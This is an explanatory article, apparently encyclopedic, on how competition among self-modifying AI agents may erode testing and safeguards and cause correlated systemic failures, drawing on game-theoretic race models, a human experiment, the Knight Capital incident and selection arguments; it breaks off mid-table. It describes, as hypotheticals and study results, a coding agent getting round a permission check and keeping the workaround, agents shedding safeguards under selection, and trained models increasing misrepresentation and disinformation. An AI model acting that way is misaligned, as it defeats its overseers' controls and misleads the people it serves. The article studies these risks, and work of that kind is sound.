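# Competition among self-modifying AI agents and the risk of sudden systemic failure

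## What self-modifying agents are and what counts as systemic failure

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It reads files or messages, calls tools such as a web browser, looks at the results and chooses its next action. A self-modifying agent is one that makes lasting changes to its own memory, tools, code, weights (the model's numerical parameters) or method of improving itself. A growing number of agents write notes for later use, build tools for future jobs and edit the code that runs them. In a few experiments, agents also alter the model's weights.

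Trading firms, software vendors, and the attackers and defenders of computer networks all face competitors who are changing their agents too. The worry is that this competition could make many agents fail quickly and together, along with something many people rely on. Nobody has observed this whole sequence. The case for it rests on a chain of separate mechanisms, each of which acts on a single change to a single agent.

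### One round of improvement

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, give that event a notation. They write the state of the system at time *t* as

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

Here $B_t$ is the computing base on which the agent runs and $\theta_t$ the weights of its model. $A_t$ covers what the agent keeps outside the weights: memory $M_t$, skills $K_t$, tools $T_t$ and workflows $W_t$. An updater $U_t$ generates candidate changes, and an evaluator $J_t$, which may be a test, a score or a judge, guides the choice among them. One round has three steps. The updater takes the current state and some recent experience $X_t$ and draws a set of candidates $D_t$ from a distribution $Q$ that depends on both:

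$$D_t \sim Q_{U_t}(\cdot \mid S_t, X_t)$$

Selection under the evaluator picks one of them, $\Delta_t^{\star}$:

$$\Delta_t^{\star} \sim \mathrm{Select}_{J_t}(D_t)$$

The function $F_S$ applies it, and the agent enters the next round in a new state:

$$S_{t+1} = F_S(S_t, \Delta_t^{\star})$$

Nothing in the equations makes the new state better or safer than the old one. The agent keeps whatever the evaluator favoured.

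Take a coding agent that repairs bugs for a company. Its experience is last week's repairs, in one of which it got round a permission check to finish the job. The updater proposes two candidates: save the workaround as a reusable skill, or save a note to ask for permission next time. If the evaluator counts finished repairs per hour, the workaround wins, and the agent will use it on jobs where nobody would have allowed it. Gong and colleagues compare two agents that hit on such a workaround. One keeps no trace of it and has merely misbehaved once. The other stores it, scores well with it and may pass it on to a model that developers later train on its work. (Repeated over many rounds, selection of this sort can wear away safeguards.)

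Self-modifying agents differ along three independent dimensions. Persistence is how long a change lasts, from a single session to all later versions. Extra thinking time on one problem does not persist, since the next call starts from the same model. Mutable scope is what the agent can change. A coding agent might have access only to its notes, or also to its tools, its weights or the script that scores its repairs. Loop closure is how much of each round of modification runs without people. It is low if an engineer must approve the agent's proposed changes, and high if the agent sets its own tasks, grades itself and installs the result. Gong and colleagues reserve the term "recursive development" for agents that change the procedures by which they produce, judge or admit later updates. Most current systems do not do this.

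### Two kinds of competition

Rivalry can enter the round in two places, which are easy to confuse.

Self-modifying agents sometimes compete directly, as when two trading agents bid in one market, two pricing agents compete for the same customers, or one agent probes a network that another defends. Each agent's behaviour is then part of the other's experience $X_t$, so when one agent updates, it changes what the other learns from next. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this co-evolution, provided that both parties change and each keeps altering the pressure on the other. Exchanging messages is not enough. Many of the paper's examples are training methods. In one, an agent that writes jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's refusals) trains against an agent that learns to refuse them. In another, AlphaStar, an AI player of a real-time strategy game,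 trained in a league with opponents that targeted its weaknesses. Each of these experiments has one owner who can stop it at any time, whereas no single owner controls the competing agents of two hedge funds.

Developers can also compete through agents that never interact. For example, two companies may sell coding agents that work on separate code for different customers. The rivalry then affects the evaluator $J_t$, because a good update becomes one that beats the other company's test scores or wins over its customers. It also affects how much time a developer allows for each round. Developers take this rivalry seriously. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic, the company redacted much of the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces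 a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

Remedies for one kind of competition may not affect the other. Limiting how fast agents can place orders on an exchange will calm trading there, but it won't slow two vendors racing to release products. Some firms face both kinds of competition. For example, a security company's agents fight live intruders while the company competes with other security companies for customers.

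### Failures of one agent and failures of many

A systemic failure is the loss of a function on which many parties depend. For example, if ten delivery firms in a city each use an agent to plan routes, the breakdown of one agent makes one firm's parcels late, but it is a systemic failure if the city's pharmacies stop receiving medicine.

Correlated failures occur together more often than they would if the agents were independent. For two agents, this means $P(A \cap B) > P(A)\,P(B)$. Suppose each of the ten agents fails on one day in a hundred. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is $10^{-20}$. If they all depend on a map service that fails on one day in a thousand, all ten will fail together about once every three years. Each agent's own failure rate will barely change, so tests of one agent at a time cannot reveal this risk.

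The map service is an example of a common-cause failure, in which one fault strikes many agents directly. In a cascade, failure spreads from agent to agent. For example, one firm's agent stops and its parcels go to the other nine. The extra load overwhelms the weakest of those, and its parcels then go to the remaining eight. Unlike a cascade, a common-cause failure can strike agents that have no connection to each other.

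Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in several descendants of one system do not establish that a fault passed between them. To find out whether one did, investigators need a record of where each component came from, and they need to test the descendants separately. Self-modification makes that record harder to keep, since an agent that fails may have rewritten itself by the next day.

### How far self-modification has come by late 2026

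Most self-modification happens in the software around the model, which engineers call the harness and which includes memory, tools, prompts and control code. *递归自我改进* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), surveyed the field up to 21 November. One system, AIDE², ran on its own for eight days and found seven improvements. Another, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, from 60.0% to 85.6% with no change to the underlying model. Changes to weights are still experimental. In the Self-Rewriting project, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen, improving in eight successive rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves. The survey also cites an analysis in which checking the changes accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of the cost, so checking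 is the obvious thing for a hurried developer to cut back on.

People at the large laboratories use agents to build the next agent, but they still direct the process. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, and Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says that such figures probably overstate the gain. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, which means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Similarly, AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of the proposed code changes went through with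 very little human involvement, 虎嗅网 reports.

So scope and persistence have grown faster than loop closure. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an October review for the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. It also found no systematic reporting from laboratories or hardware vendors on how much AI research and development AI now does. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), quoted by the AI blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the company's first externally released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This classification describes the model's capability and does not mean that OpenAI has given it control of the improvement loop.

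AIDE², ELITE and Self-Rewriting are research experiments, and the figures for Anthropic and Google cover coding and research inside those companies. Neither kind of evidence shows how self-modifying agents behave when deployed among rivals. Whether an agent installs a change itself or an engineer installs it with the agent's help matters little for the risk of joint failure, because either way the update goes into use after a limited time for checking.

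### The dispute over speed

METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November after an eleven-week investigation, is the best outside measurement so far of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own development. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

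The speed-up figure is uncertain, and METR's own range runs from 1.3 to 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concedes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The result also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump and no change in the underlying rate. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, and Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public. A faster pace on well-defined tasks seems likely, but outsiders cannot check much beyond that.

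The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the acceleration does not currently sustain itself, because improving AI meets diminishing returns at every step. If output grows as input raised to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input; at a power of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Fitting a power law to those two numbers gives an exponent of about 0.1, though much else at OpenAI surely changed in the meantime. Naam tentatively estimates that the software feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

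Naam also doubts that adding more agents will close the gap. In a 2026 model of an intelligence explosion, Alan Chan and colleagues assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. But in the experiments Naam reviews, the gains from extra agents either grow only logarithmically, so that each tenfold increase adds the same small amount, or flatten out. He admits that there are few such experiments. Toby Ord's related mathematical result, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is that growth towards infinity in finite time is possible only if the time for each cycle of the loop rapidly approaches zero.

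METR and Naam can both be right, since a self-improvement loop too weak to run away may still double the pace of progress for a while. Most of the risk of joint failure would remain even if Naam is right about everything. Checks lapse when updates arrive faster than people can test them, however small each update is. Agents share a weakness because they share a component. Mutual adaptation goes wrong when rivals adjust too sharply to one another, and an agent that rewrites its tools every night forces its rivals to keep adjusting even if it becomes no more capable. Naam himself finds that extra agents add speed even where they add little intelligence. Diminishing returns would reduce these dangers if they led developers to update less often.

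An intelligence explosion is necessary only for the more extreme claim that agents will outgrow every human ability to inspect or repair them. Fast-compounding self-improvement would also worsen the ordinary mechanisms of failure, because it would shorten every round.

### From risk factors to a chain

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard classification of failures among multiple agents. It distinguishes miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not, as when sellers fix prices. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group of agents showing goals or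 abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security.

When Hammond and colleagues wrote, advanced systems of many agents were rare or confined to settings such as automated warehouses. That has changed. Naam describes an 88-hour run in which OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once on one mathematical problem. The taxonomy still fits, but it is a list of overlapping entries. The argument about competing self-modifying agents puts some of those entries in an order.

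| Link in the chain | What happens | Nearest entry in Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped checks | Developers in a race test each update less | Conflict: social dilemmas |
| Lost safeguards | Evaluators favour agents that drop costly limits | Selection pressures: undesirable dispositions from competition |
| Shared weaknesses | Rivals come to depend on the same models and methods | Network effects: homogeneity and correlated failures |
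| Unstable mutual adaptation | Agents react to one another too sharply to settle | Destabilising dynamics: feedback loops, cycles, chaos |
| Spread through shared infrastructure | One failure overloads or infects the next agent | Network effects: error propagation; multi-agent security: cascading security failures |
| Collapse past a threshold | A small further shock removes a function that many need | Destabilising dynamics: phase transitions |

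A disaster could happen without every link in the chain. A faulty update to a model that many agents depend on could stop them all in an afternoon, even if the agents were not competing and no failure spread from one to another. The earlier links make such an event more likely and leave fewer reserves for coping with it, so slow erosion could end in what the AI researcher Paul Christiano has called a correlated automation failure.

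## How competition reduces checking before a change is released

Testing an update before release takes time and money, and a rival who skips testing can release sooner. Competition can reduce testing even when every developer is well informed and fairly careful, if the first to release keeps the gain while everyone shares the damage from a faulty update.

### Testing or releasing first

Suppose two companies sell competing agents and each has an update ready. The numbers here are invented. A company that releases ahead of its rival gains 5, and the rival loses 5. If both release at the same moment, neither gets ahead. A tested update is safe, but each untested one has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that costs everybody 100. An untested update therefore adds an expected cost of 2 to each company, whoever released it. The first company's expected results are:

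| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 0 | −7 |
| **Company skips testing** | +3 | about −4 |

If the company alone skips testing, it gains 5 and has an expected cost of 2. If it tests while the rival skips, it loses 5 to the rival and still has the expected cost of 2. If both skip, the gains cancel and the chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.98^2$, or just under 4%, so the expected cost to each is about 4. Skipping is better whatever the rival does, since it yields 3 rather than 0 if the rival tests, and about −4 rather than −7 if the rival skips. Both companies therefore skip and end up worse off than if both had tested, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

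If all ten agents skip testing, the chance of disaster rises to $1 - 0.98^{10}$, about 18%. If one of them went back to testing, the chance would fall to 16.6%. That would save the agent's owner about 1.7 in expected losses, much less than the 5 the owner would lose by falling behind. It would also save the other nine owners about 15 in total, but the owner whose agent does the testing would get none of that.

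The dilemma arises only when the risk is small. Once an untested update has more than about a 5% chance of disaster, a selfish company will test it, because its own expected loss exceeds the 5 it could gain. Companies are therefore most likely to skip testing for updates that look almost safe, and self-modifying agents produce many of these. If both companies release one untested update a week, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is 88%. A company also decides whether to test based on its estimate of the risk, and it can't learn the actual risk without testing.

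### A race with one winner

Companies can usually reduce testing without giving it up entirely. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competitors will cut safety precautions. In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

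A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. $\mu$ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. At $\mu = 1$, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

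The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. It is easiest to find if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in place of a rival is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it might have won anyway, with probability $1/n$, and its AI is now riskier by $\varepsilon$, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the two balance:

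$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

The chance of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$, where $n$ is the number of teams, $e$ is the enmity between them, and $\mu$ is the role of skill. The chance rises with more teams or more enmity, and falls as skill matters more, reaching zero once $\mu$ equals $en$. For two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, it is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to zero.

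Knowing more about the teams' capabilities generally increases the risk. A team that knows only its own capability $x$ chooses safety $x/(en - e + 1)$, up to the maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the most risk. If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap $\Delta$ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is $s$, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under $s - \Delta$. It then expects a payoff of about $s - \Delta$, compared with $s(1 - e)$ if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever $s$ is greater than $\Delta/e$, so the leader cuts its safety to $\Delta/e$ to deter this. If the top two are equally capable, both cut their safety to zero.

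These are the chances of disaster that follow from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Weight of skill $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

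When teams know only their own capability (the bottom two rows), going from two teams to five instead lowers the danger slightly, from 5% to 4%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

AI companies publish benchmark scores and release dates, so they are probably closer to the last column than to the others. In other respects the model fits self-modifying agents badly. It has a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Self-modifying agents race again with every update, and the losers also release their updates, so the risks accumulate as they did with the ten agents. However, hardly any single update offers a prize large enough to justify abandoning every precaution.

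### Races over many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models repeated races by simulating a population of developers who copy whichever strategy has earned the most so far. A race lasts $W$ rounds, with a small benefit in each round and a large prize $B$ at the end. Unsafe developers move $v$ times as fast as safe ones and save the cost of precautions, but with probability $p$ they lose everything they have won. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

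When the final prize dwarfs everything else, the arithmetic is short. Two safe developers share the prize, which works out at $B/2W$ each per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner but may lose it all, so each expects $v(1-p)B/2W$. The group therefore does better by being safe if

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

Imitation also depends on what happens when a safe developer meets an unsafe one, and there the unsafe one takes the whole prize. Over one meeting with each type, an unsafe developer expects $3v(1-p)B/2W$ and a safe one only $B/2W$. Safe behaviour spreads only if

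$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, yet imitation leads the population to develop unsafely. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from the other four.

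The outcome changes when the final prize is a long way off, because the benefits of each round then count for more. At a 60% risk, the safe and the conditional developers win out, and speed matters much less than the chance of being caught cutting corners. A company that sells monthly updates to a coding agent is in something like this long race. A company that believes it is about to build the first fully automated AI researcher will behave as if it is in a short race, even if that belief is wrong.

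Han and colleagues also conclude that regulation does harm when the risk is below the lower threshold, because unsafe development then leaves everyone better off. That conclusion depends on the generous assumption that developers can lose only their winnings. One extension lets a disaster hurt rivals too, but no version of the model includes harm to people outside the race. In the invented example, a disaster does far more damage than the prize is worth, and the gains from speed cancel out when both companies skip the check, so skipping by both is harmful at any level of risk.

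### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people under competitive pressure behave like this. The experiment recruited 471 people online, and the analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, whatever the rival chose. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose all earnings from the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had played Unsafe in every round.

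The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected players facing the 90% risk to choose Unsafe less often than those facing 60%, but both groups chose it in 56% of decisions (the standardised difference, Cohen's *d*, was a negligible 0.03). They also expected people's taste for gambling to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no sign that it did. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the others (*d* of 0.32 to 0.34).

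The rival's last move did predict an unsafe choice. In the fullest models, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of doing the same. This analysis was exploratory, and it does not prove that one move caused the next, because the two players in a pair share a whole history. In the preplanned statistical model, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout, the effect is less than half as large and just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

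The finding in the paper's title is weaker still. Of the four main regressions that include the players' positions in the race, only one shows that being ahead significantly lowered the odds of an unsafe choice (*p* = 0.048). In that regression, each step of lead lowered the odds by about a quarter, but this estimate applies only when both players had just played Safe. The effect depended significantly on the player's own last move. When the player had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate is that being ahead raised the odds of an unsafe choice. In the model planned beforehand, the effect of being ahead is not quite significant (*p* = 0.064).

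The experiment is modest evidence that people cut corners when a rival does, and very weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Its conditions were also very different from those at an AI company. The players were anonymous, played for about 20 minutes and stood to win a few pounds. They had no customers, engineers or regulators to answer to, and their risks affected nobody else. The most informative result may be the failed prediction, because it suggests that a much larger personal risk does not make people in a race much more careful.

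### Knight Capital's untested server

On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new trading programme for small investors, and the broker Knight Capital wanted its customers to have access from the first day. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight began installing new code on its order-routing servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

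The eighth server still held a trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was originally able to stop sending orders when a customer's request was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the old function's activation flag. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that flag triggered the old function, which kept sending orders after customers' requests were complete. Within 45 minutes, Knight had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million as a result.

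From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails naming the disabled function, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no automatic limit that would have stopped the orders once the firm's positions grew too large.

Knight's software was neither AI nor self-modifying, and the failure mainly affected one firm, although other traders paid distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight made more than half of all trades. It is also unclear how much the deadline contributed. The SEC attributed the installation error to missing procedures and did not claim that anyone was rushing. The case does show how little effort a missing check can take compared with the damage it would prevent. Having a second person compare the eight servers would probably have been enough.

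Installing the code in stages did not help Knight either, because the fault did nothing until live orders used the flag. The same could happen to an agent that keeps a library of old skills and tools. An update may pass every test for days and then call an old tool that nobody has tried since the agent last rewrote the code around it.

### Reasons to be careful

Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake, which is one reason to doubt that companies will skip tests as readily as the race models imply. Its penalties came to $12 million (SEC 2013), far less than its trading loss. Liability can also make a company pay for harm to others. In the two-company example, a company that skips testing alone comes out 3 ahead. If the law makes it repay the rival's 100 after a disaster, that adds an expected cost of 2, so it still comes out 1 ahead. If it must compensate nine other companies, the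 expected cost is 18, and skipping leaves it 15 worse off.

Legal liability is a limited deterrent because a bankrupt company cannot pay for all the damage it caused, and a court must first trace the disaster to a particular update, which is hard if the agent has changed itself since. Reputation is limited in a similar way, since customers can only punish faults that they can trace. A company also has to know about a risk before the prospect of paying for it can make anyone careful, and Knight failed to check its servers even though doing so was in its own interest.

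Repetition is a better reason for optimism. Suppose the two companies face the same choice with each update, and each tests for as long as the other does. A company that skips testing gains 3 once, then loses about 4 in every later round because both skip from then on. Continuing to test is worthwhile if the chance of another round is more than about 43%. This only works if each company can see whether the other is testing. Knowing a rival's conduct can therefore reduce the danger, although knowing a rival's strength increased it in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Matching each other's choices can also keep both companies skipping tests, as may have happened with some pairs in the experiment.

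The case from self-interest has its fullest statement in a preprint about states. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let two states choose between pausing the development of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) and racing towards it. They put the chance that a racing winner loses control of its AI at 15%. The important difference from Armstrong and colleagues is that losing control can cost a state more than a safe win would gain it. Let $C$ be its cost, measured against a safe win worth 1. If the other state pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

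$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left[1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1-s}{\sigma}\right)\right]q - 1$$

Here $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and $s = 0.85$ is the safety level of a racing state. The number $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about the technology, and $q$ is the state's chance of losing if both pause.

For two equal states with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the threshold is about 1.6, and both race if losing control would do less harm than that. For a state whose rival is racing, a second formula gives a threshold of about 8.9, above which a state should pause whatever the other does. Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to race if it doesn't. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins. A state that is far behind has a larger $q$, so it needs a stronger reason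 to stop and may keep racing while the leader pauses.

The argument applies to a company almost as well as to a state when the danger is losing control of a superintelligence, because that would ruin the developer along with everyone else. It is much weaker for an ordinary update, because self-interest protects best against the dangers that look worst beforehand. A risk of 15% is high enough to frighten anyone, but the dilemma in the invented example comes from a 2% risk of a disaster that the company expects to survive.

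Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They cite a 2023 letter, signed by over 30,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year. But governments can be worried about AI and still race to develop it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competition among developers or states would cause catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nothing changed. With practical precautions, the estimate fell below 10%. The panel gave all 24 risks it considered at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions, so these estimates may partly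 reflect a general pessimism.

### How developers behaved in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Developers weakened earlier pledges to pause, as the race models predict, but there were also real pauses and calls for the industry to agree on a slower pace.

Both sides can explain the pauses. A developer that pauses after a frightening incident may just have learned that its risk is 10% rather than 2%, and at 10% even the selfish company in the invented example tests its updates. A developer that paused without such a warning, while its rivals carried on and took its customers, would be stronger evidence for restraint. A promise to pause only if rivals do is harder to classify. It resembles the conditional strategy in the model of Han and colleagues, which can keep two careful developers careful but fails as soon as one of them stops being careful.

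A developer in either situation would also be likely to call for a common pace, so public statements cannot show which situation the AI industry is in. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone wants an agreement and everyone wants to break it, so it needs penalties. In the middle range of the model by Roussel and colleagues, each side would keep its word if it could be sure the other would too, and reliable inspection might be enough. Which of these describes the AI industry is perhaps the most important open question about how competition reduces checking.

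Developers also keep secrets from one another, as Anthropic did in November when it redacted METR's report. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that hides its strength may make the race safer. Hiding how it tests its updates would make the race more dangerous, because rivals would have no reason to trust it. An outside evaluator could in principle report on the testing and keep the rest confidential. Developers would still be tempted to release first, but a careful developer could find out whether its rivals were being careful too.

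## How selection among self-modifying agents wears away safeguards

Companies may choose to skip a test to beat a rival, but safeguards can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove them, because many of them hinder performance. The coding agent's permission workaround was selected this way, since the evaluator counted only finished repairs.

### The arithmetic of selection

Imagine a company with 100 coding agents (the numbers are invented). Ninety of them ask permission before deleting files, and each of these finishes 95 jobs a day. The other ten never ask, and each finishes 100. Every night the company replaces the whole fleet with copies of that day's agents, in proportion to the jobs each one finished. If $p$ is the share of cautious agents, and $w_c$ and $w_r$ are the jobs that a cautious and a reckless agent finish, the next day's share is

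$$p' = \frac{p\,w_c}{p\,w_c + (1-p)\,w_r}$$

After one night the cautious share falls from 90% to 89.5%, which nobody would notice. It drops below half after 43 nights and is about 5% after 100. A smaller loss of output only slows the decline. If asking permission reduced an agent's output by 1% instead of 5%, the share would take 219 nights to drop below half.

Biologists have a general formula for such changes, the Price equation. Let $z$ be 1 for an agent that has the safeguard and 0 for one that lacks it, and let $w$ be the number of copies an agent leaves, with average $\bar w$. The change in the share of agents with the safeguard is

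$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The first term is selection, and it is negative when agents with the safeguard leave fewer copies than agents without it. The second term covers changes during copying, such as an agent losing a safeguard while rewriting its own notes. Suppose that asking permission had no effect on how many copies an agent left, but 1% of the cautious agents lost the habit at each update and never regained it. After 100 updates, only 33% of the fleet would still ask. Competition drives the selection term, but an agent with no rivals can still lose a safeguard during copying.

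Selection can also strengthen a safeguard. If asking permission prevented so many botched deletions that cautious agents finished more jobs, their share would grow.

### Natural selection and selfish agents

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends this reasoning to the whole future population of AI agents. Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, and competing AI agents could easily meet all three. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, in the sense that their behaviour spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whatever they intend.

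In his main example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also profit from crime. Even if it rarely does so, it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Speed makes this worse, because selection depends on the number of generations, and an AI system might go through many in a day.

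Having more options leads to an agent being copied more only if the evaluator doesn't penalise the extra options, and Hendrycks's argument is weakest on this point. His historical evidence is that AI became less transparent as it became more capable. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but they can't inspect systems that learn from data in the same way. Competition probably contributed to this loss of transparency. In the same period, though, developers added safeguards that a chess program never needed, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

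The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find the argument "not compelling as it stands". They reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more people direct it from above. Dog breeders, for instance, select among animals that vary and reproduce, and the dogs they produce are mostly obedient. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats a warning that accompanies this reply, that AI evolving without human supervision could gravely endanger human societies. A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* takes that possibility seriously and, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), announces an era of "evolvable AI".

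People still direct most of the selection among AI agents in late 2026, which supports Boudry and Friederich's argument. But while a dog breeder can see whether a dog bites, developers often select agents by a score. If the score leaves out a safeguard, having a person read the score does not protect that safeguard.

### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models are scored on an audience's approval. They trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, election statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each market used separate sets of 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and evaluation. El and Zou instructed the models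 to stay truthful.

For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, another model, played an audience of twenty people with different life stories, who gave their thoughts on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the message-writing model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains it to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. Text feedback does the same and also trains it to predict the audience's thoughts.

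A second model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and looked for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages with each problem and, in brackets, the relative change from the untrained model. The last column shows how often the trained model beat its untrained version, where 50% is a tie.

| Market and problem | Model | Before | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback | Win rate after each method |
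|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) | 50.1%, 50.5% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) | 56.3%, 55.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) | 52.4%, 53.0% |
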